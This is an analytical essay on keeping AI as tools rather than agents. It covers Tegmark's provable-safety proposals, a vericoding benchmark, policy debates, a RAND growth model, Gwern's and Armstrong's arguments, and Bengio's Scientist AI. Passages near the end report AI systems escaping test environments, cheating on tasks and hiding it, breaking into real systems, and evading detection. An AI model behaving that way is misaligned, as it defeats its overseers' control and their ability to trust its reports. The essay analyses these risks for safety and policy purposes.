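Tegmark's group has tested a different step, from specification to verified program, which he calls "vericoding". *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications and tests nine language models on a large set of them. One specification is for a function that adds two binary numbers, and it requires the output to be a valid binary number equal to the sum of the inputs. The model must write the function and prove that it meets the specification for every valid input. Models usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

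| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dafny** | 2,334 | 82% | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% |
| **Rust, with the Verus checker** | 2,166 | 44% | GPT-5, 30.9% |
| **Lean** | 2,361 | 27% | GPT-5, 17.9% |

The figures of 82%, 44% and 27% pool the successes of all nine models, so no single model achieved them. Tegmark also quotes a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year on an easier job, proving that existing Dafny code is correct, but the 68% is one model's score and the 96% is pooled across the whole group. The best single model reached 89%, which is still fast progress. Bursuc and colleagues attribute Lean's low score mainly to models having trained on proofs in mathematics rather than proofs about code.

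These scores come from 2025 models and probably understate what current ones can do. The tasks' small size is a more lasting limit, because most solutions are under 100 lines and success fell as they grew longer. Researchers have begun to work with larger programs. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* pairs the benchmark with another that requires proofs within an existing codebase. Tegmark's collaborators are also verifying the messaging app Signal. None of this work yet tests whether AI can turn a powerful network's knowledge into code.

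### Who writes the specification?

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knows how to write a specification for "does no harm in the world". For a machine that makes DNA, "never make a sequence on this list" is easy to formalise, but "never make anything that could start a pandemic" would need a mathematical account of viruses, immune systems and human behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that AI should release only provably safe designs for biological molecules runs into this problem. Society runs drug trials because nobody can deduce from first principles what a molecule will do in a body, so the FDA would never approve anything if it required a proof instead of a trial.

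*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several versions of this objection. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that "provably safe" AGI is feasible, because any proof about the real world rests on current physics and could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A more ordinary failure, such as a false assumption about users, seems more likely to me than new physics.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that provable safety can achieve a great deal with properties that are easy to specify, such as "nobody can enter this computer without valid credentials". That is a good reason to do the work, and secure computers would make AI harder to steal or misuse. But proving such properties wouldn't be enough for an AGI to meet the Future of Life Institute's rules, which also require the company to prove that the system resists malicious use. Even small specifications can be wrong.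 When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly, so their proofs, though valid, didn't establish what the original task intended.

### The debate with Dean Ball

Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The debate was about the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. Ball first argued that a prohibition would need a statute defining superintelligence. He imagined a system that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up science and outdoes every lawyer and programmer. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous, but under many definitions the ban would cover it.

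Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It would instead define unacceptable harms and require companies to show that their systems avoid them. This is a good answer, but as Ball noticed, it turns a ban into a licensing system. Part of the problem remains, because the law must still specify who needs a licence. Tegmark suggested requiring one for any system that "plausible experts" think could cause harm, a standard that a company's lawyers could dispute for years.

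Ball also objected that AI is too general for this kind of approval. He said the FAA asks manufacturers to make positive statements about a plane's parts, down to the chemistry of a turbine, rather than to prove that the plane won't crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that does almost everything. He would instead regulate the uses of AI, as health inspectors regulate a restaurant and not its computers, and would require companies that make DNA to screen their orders for pathogens. Tegmark replied that governments set the overall level of risk and leave the engineering to companies. Both are partly right about aviation. The FAA does set an overall risk limit, but manufacturers can meet it only because they know so much about the parts.

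Ball also feared that threatened industries would capture the regulator. He wouldn't worry much about nine judges voting on whether a new model would take over the world, but a panel that included unions and other interested groups might block a useful model because it would eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed this could happen and proposed starting with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government. By his own account, though, some of the prohibition's supporters signed because they feared losing control, others because they feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders because of human dignity. A coalition with such varied concerns is unlikely to stop at one requirement, which strengthens Ball's point.

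Ball argued that scientists have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do so, perhaps a global cartel of governments, and Ball considers tyranny a worse danger than losing a race to China. Tegmark's closest reply was that drug companies compete to be the first to meet the standard. The drug model helps his case, because any company can seek permission to test an unapproved drug. The Future of Life Institute's rules for AGI similarly allow training under an approved plan, but they would favour companies that can afford the paperwork, and they ban all training above the compute cap.

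Ball would instead rely on existing liability law, under which a company that recklessly releases a system must pay for the damage. Standards would develop from experience over a decade or more. "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Tegmark asked. Ball conceded that liability fails when the damage exceeds what a company owns, but he saw no persuasive account of how extinction would happen. Tegmark said that learning from mistakes had worked for cars and fire, but that even one mistake is too many with hydrogen bombs.

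Much of the disagreement comes from their different estimates of the risk. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, and Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation above 90%. The two men are closer on a narrow safety test than on a general regulator that could block releases. Ball said he was open to having laboratories make guarantees based on empirical tests of their models, depending on the details.

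### How far US policy moved in 2026

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new AI models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A White House official dismissed the reports as "speculation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026).

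The officials who wanted access without a veto got their way. The order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The review period resembles the 60 days Kelsey had, but she also had the power to object. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

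Outsiders can't tell what the government tests AI models for, whereas a drug company's rivals and critics at least know what the FDA asks for. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Forlini (2026) had reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies knew the details.

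On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. This accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

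Outside auditors are a step towards the independent experts Tegmark calls for, but the company being audited hires them, and they have no deadline. The published commitments set no maximum level of risk, and a company that received a damning audit could still legally release its model. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2025 that competition would push companies to abandon voluntary promises like these.

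Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Only Congress could create a lasting power to refuse approval, like the FDA's. Congress was considering how to regulate frontier AI in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to show legislators the framework it was already using.

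## Whether tools are enough, and whether they stay tools

If tools could do nearly everything people want from AGI, people would lose little under an approval system that held AGI back for decades. Tegmark thinks tools can do this. His examples in *The Hopium Wars* include better medicines, driverless cars that cut road deaths, cleaner ways to generate and store energy, and lessons tailored to each student. He counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders don't want to lose control of it. He predicts that tools would make both the United States and China richer by a far greater factor than either could gain by taking over the planet. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so for Americans that factor would have to be well above four. Tegmark gives no date or calculation for this prediction.

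In Lisbon, Tegmark asked his audience who wanted AI to help cure diseases and solve problems, and many people raised their hands, Nextgov reported. Their response is evidence of what people want from AI, but not of which kind of AI can provide it.

Aguirre argues the point more fully in Keep The Future Human. He says that people have barely begun to use the systems they have, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Narrow systems already outdo people at the tasks they are built for, and Aguirre sees room for systems between narrow and general. A developer could spend half a computing budget on general training and half on a small range of tasks, producing a system with superhuman skill in one field and near-human general knowledge. Medicine already has millions of talented researchers, so he would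 give them better tools instead of building a million digital geniuses.

Tegmark admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that AGI's benefits will still be there once someone can build it safely, whereas nobody can undo a loss of control. He says "almost everyone" would still get to enjoy those benefits, the exceptions being people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, so a two-decade wait would cover more than a billion deaths. AGI might have prevented many of them or very few.

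### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much restricting AI to tools would reduce economic growth. Sytsma names Tegmark as the advocate of tools and the independent researcher Gwern as the advocate of agents. The model covers 2025 to 2045, and Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different random values for the uncertain quantities.

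In "Tool World", output is K⁰·³⁵ × (A × H)⁰·⁶⁵, where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. AI affects output only through A, by making human researchers 10% to 90% more productive. In "Agent World", H becomes H + ωM, where M is the number of AI agents and ω is how many people's work one agent does, between 1 and 10. Agents also do research on their own. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, their number can grow faster than the stock of hardware as computing gets cheaper.

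| | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean annual growth** | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| **Median annual growth** | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| **Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no further AI** | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times larger. A few runs with explosive growth raise these averages. The median advantage is 2.6 points, which over 20 years compounds to a GDP about 1.7 times larger. In about 2% of runs, Tool World comes out slightly ahead because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

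Tool World's economy grows by about half in 20 years, and AI accounts for only 3% of its final size, which is nothing like the future Tegmark describes. This result comes largely from the model's set-up. Sytsma acknowledges that the model makes human population the bottleneck in Tool World by definition. The model also leaves out whatever tools do outside research, so a program that let every accountant work twice as fast would add nothing to output, and neither would a driverless lorry, which Tegmark would count as a tool.

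Agent World assumes that developers have solved alignment and control and that the economy adjusts without friction. Agents that people can control are tools under Tegmark's definition, so he would allow them. The study therefore estimates the loss from waiting 20 years for agents that it assumes would be safe from the start.

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on how risk-averse the planner is. This calculation counts only output up to 2045 and uses a discount rate of 8%. The upper figure is for the most risk-tolerant planner in the study, who values output by its square root and would be indifferent between Tool World and the alternative if Tool World's output were 23% higher than the model predicts.

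That allows a rough estimate of how much risk this planner would accept. Suppose that in Agent World, humans lose control at the outset with probability q, ending all output. The planner is indifferent when (1 − q) × √1.23 = 1, so q is about 10%. Tegmark thinks the risk is far higher, so he should choose Tool World even if he accepts RAND's growth figures, while Dean Ball thinks it is far lower and should choose Agent World. The acceptable risk would rise if the estimate included growth after 2045 and fall if it counted the lives at stake.

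In the model, agents add little to growth when they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they make up more than 90%, the advantage by 2045 is between 15 and 30 percentage points a year, with different figures in different passages of the study. If this is right, a few closely supervised agents would bring only a small part of the growth that full replacement would. The threshold depends on assumptions about how research gets harder as knowledge grows, and nobody has data on how large numbers of AI researchers would change that.

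### General models and the mathematics of 2026

When Tegmark wrote his essay, the makers of AlphaFold, a narrow system, had just won a Nobel Prize, but the most striking results of 2026 came from general-purpose models. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

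These results support Tegmark's case insofar as the models worked for people. A model that returns a proof or counterexample that others can check before relying on it is close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool in 2012. The models were useful without running a laboratory or a company.

But the Future of Life Institute's tiers would put such general, expert-level models in RT2 or RT3, above AlphaFold, so their makers could not release them without an approved bound on risk or a formal proof of control. OpenAI might still have been able to use its model internally, but mathematicians elsewhere might not have had access to Fable. So the year's mathematics is good evidence for AI under human direction, but not for the narrow tools that could go "full steam ahead" under the institute's rules.

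It is less clear how much of this applies to medicine. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in mathematics a program can check candidate solutions using negligible resources, so it is worth generating and scoring many of them. Each test of a biomedical hypothesis is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A much more intelligent system would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Restricting AI to tools may therefore hold back medicine less than mathematics, which would make Aguirre's "real cost" somewhat smaller. Zitnik's proposal also leaves scientists to choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results arrive.

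Some research systems are more autonomous. The AI Scientist goes from idea to finished paper by itself, and one of its manuscripts passed peer review at a 2025 workshop, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). That is a far smaller achievement than the mathematical results, though it came from older models.

### Gwern's case for agents

Tools could be good enough and still be replaced by something better. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses "tool" in the older sense of a system that only informs people, and gives two reasons to expect agents to replace such systems.

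The economic reason is that people are slow. If human decisions take up a fraction h of the time a job needs, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times faster. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a human overseer can at most double its speed through better software. Users also mostly want a result rather than advice, such as reaching a destination rather than getting directions to it.

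People may also stop contributing anything useful to a tool's decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human partners mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern says, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks. An overseer who can no longer judge the machine's choices will tend to approve them all, so keeping that person adds no safety.

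The strength of the economic argument for removing human approval depends on how much of the total time approval takes. In a laboratory where each experiment takes 30 days and a scientist then takes a day to approve the next one, removing the scientist would save only about 3% of the time. In trading or a drone war, removing the person could decide who wins. Medicine, the benefit that Tegmark and Aguirre stress most, is one of the fields where human approval slows work least.

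Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. Suppose a system must find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly 1/ε randomly chosen examples to locate the point to within ε. If it chooses its own examples, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that is about 10 examples instead of 1,000. Systems can also learn which parts of an input to examine and how long to compute before answering. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

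Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent that takes no actions is just a tool. This proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument about learning seems right, but it weakens Tegmark's case less than Karnofsky's. Many of Gwern's "actions" take place inside a calculation or a training run. AlphaGo chose millions of moves without gaining any power outside a board game, and it would count as a tool under Tegmark's definition. The economic argument is more serious for Tegmark because, if it is right, customers will pay to remove the supervision that makes a general system controllable.

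### How a tool might become an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could turn it into an agent. When someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be far better than the others at getting things done. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool is, the better this plan is. The plan need not be explicit about this. It might recommend copying the software into another program, or arrange for the user to keep consulting the tool and doing whatever it recommends.

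One commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that the tool can suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan can still be to make the tool an agent. His answer meets that objection, but someone still has to carry out the plan. Another commenter asked how to keep people from adding a little more agency each time, when every addition seems like a good idea. Without any scheming advice from a tool, AI companies have since made their models into agents because customers wanted agents.

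Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a company that wanted a tool could still end up with an agent. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs trained to be more effective tend to become more driven. Developers reward success at hard tasks, and success at a long task takes initiative and persistence. Training also rewards cheating that goes unnoticed. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid it.

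In these examples, models do things nobody asked for in order to finish an assigned task. It is a further claim that training also gives models goals of their own that last beyond the task.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they had recklessly pursued the task at the risk of real harm. Its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. These findings support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about drive. They also show the gap in Gwern's proof, since these agents had not learned when to stop acting.

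Anthropic, however, found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Some of the models tried to stop. The models were agents from the start, told to attack something and run without the usual safeguards, so the cases don't show a passive tool turning into an agent. The main lesson for Tegmark is that an AI can stick to the goal a person gave it and still be out of that person's control.

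Anthropic's finding covers only its own four cases. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes the year's wider set of incidents, in which agents tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

### Can design or law keep them tools?

One reply to Gwern is that AI models get most of their ability from learning to predict. For chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation, nearly all the computing power went into learning to predict text, and a small amount of further training made the result useful. An agent would then be a small addition to a large passive model, and developers could keep improving the passive part. This reply is weaker now because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a result. It never offered much reassurance about safety, since a small addition is easy to make.

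Aguirre proposes that developers instead build capable systems out of limited parts under human supervision. He concedes that this might take more engineering than training one enormous network. His proposed caps on computation are partly meant to give developers a reason to do it anyway, by preventing them from training the enormous network.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, wants to remove agency from the core of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It would help human scientists, check the actions that other AI agents propose, and assist research on building smarter systems safely. The design also offers an answer to Gwern's argument about learning, because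 a system can calculate which experiment would be most informative without having a goal that the result would affect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the design as a bet that growing capability can go into explanation instead of open-ended agency.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the central component, the Predictor. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so human goals appear as facts to explain, not examples to imitate. Training rewards the Predictor only for fitting a fixed body of data, not for what happens after it answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, contrasts this with current assistants, which learn to please and so, in effect, to care about the consequences of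 what they say. A separate program takes any actions, and a guardrail blocks an answer if the Predictor judges it too likely that releasing the answer would cause harm.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For a serious harm to get past the guardrail, the Predictor's estimates of the danger would have to be consistently too low across many questions. If 50 such errors were necessary and each had an independent chance of one half, the probability of all 50 would be less than one in 10¹⁴. But errors in a neural network are not independent, and one mistaken idea could distort many answers. The proof therefore depends on its assumptions that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them. Bengio and his co-authors also specify what separating claims from facts must achieve, but they don't provide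 an algorithm for doing it.

Scientist AI may show how to build a powerful tool with no drive of its own, but its design can't stop the owner from making that tool part of an agent. Someone could ask even a perfectly honest Predictor for the predicted results of a thousand possible actions, then carry out the best one and repeat. The paper excludes deliberate misuse from its guarantee, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. LawZero is now researching such extensions. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal leaves the consequences of its own success unexamined, and the use of the Predictor to build agents seems to be one of them.

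The remaining obstacle is the law, and Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Sytsma's model gives an idea of how strong that pressure is. In the median run, if agents can start to multiply a year earlier, that is worth about 60% of a year's GDP.

Laws sometimes withstand such pressure. Airliners still carry pilots, although autopilots do most of the flying and human error contributes to most accidents. But the savings from removing pilots are tiny compared with those in Sytsma's model, and no country fears that a rival's pilotless planes will overthrow it. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes would make unsupervised agents more expensive to run, which is an appropriate remedy for an economic problem. It would work best where supervision adds little expense, as in a laboratory. When an action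 must be taken within seconds, a rule can require a person to approve it, but that person will have little time to exercise judgement.
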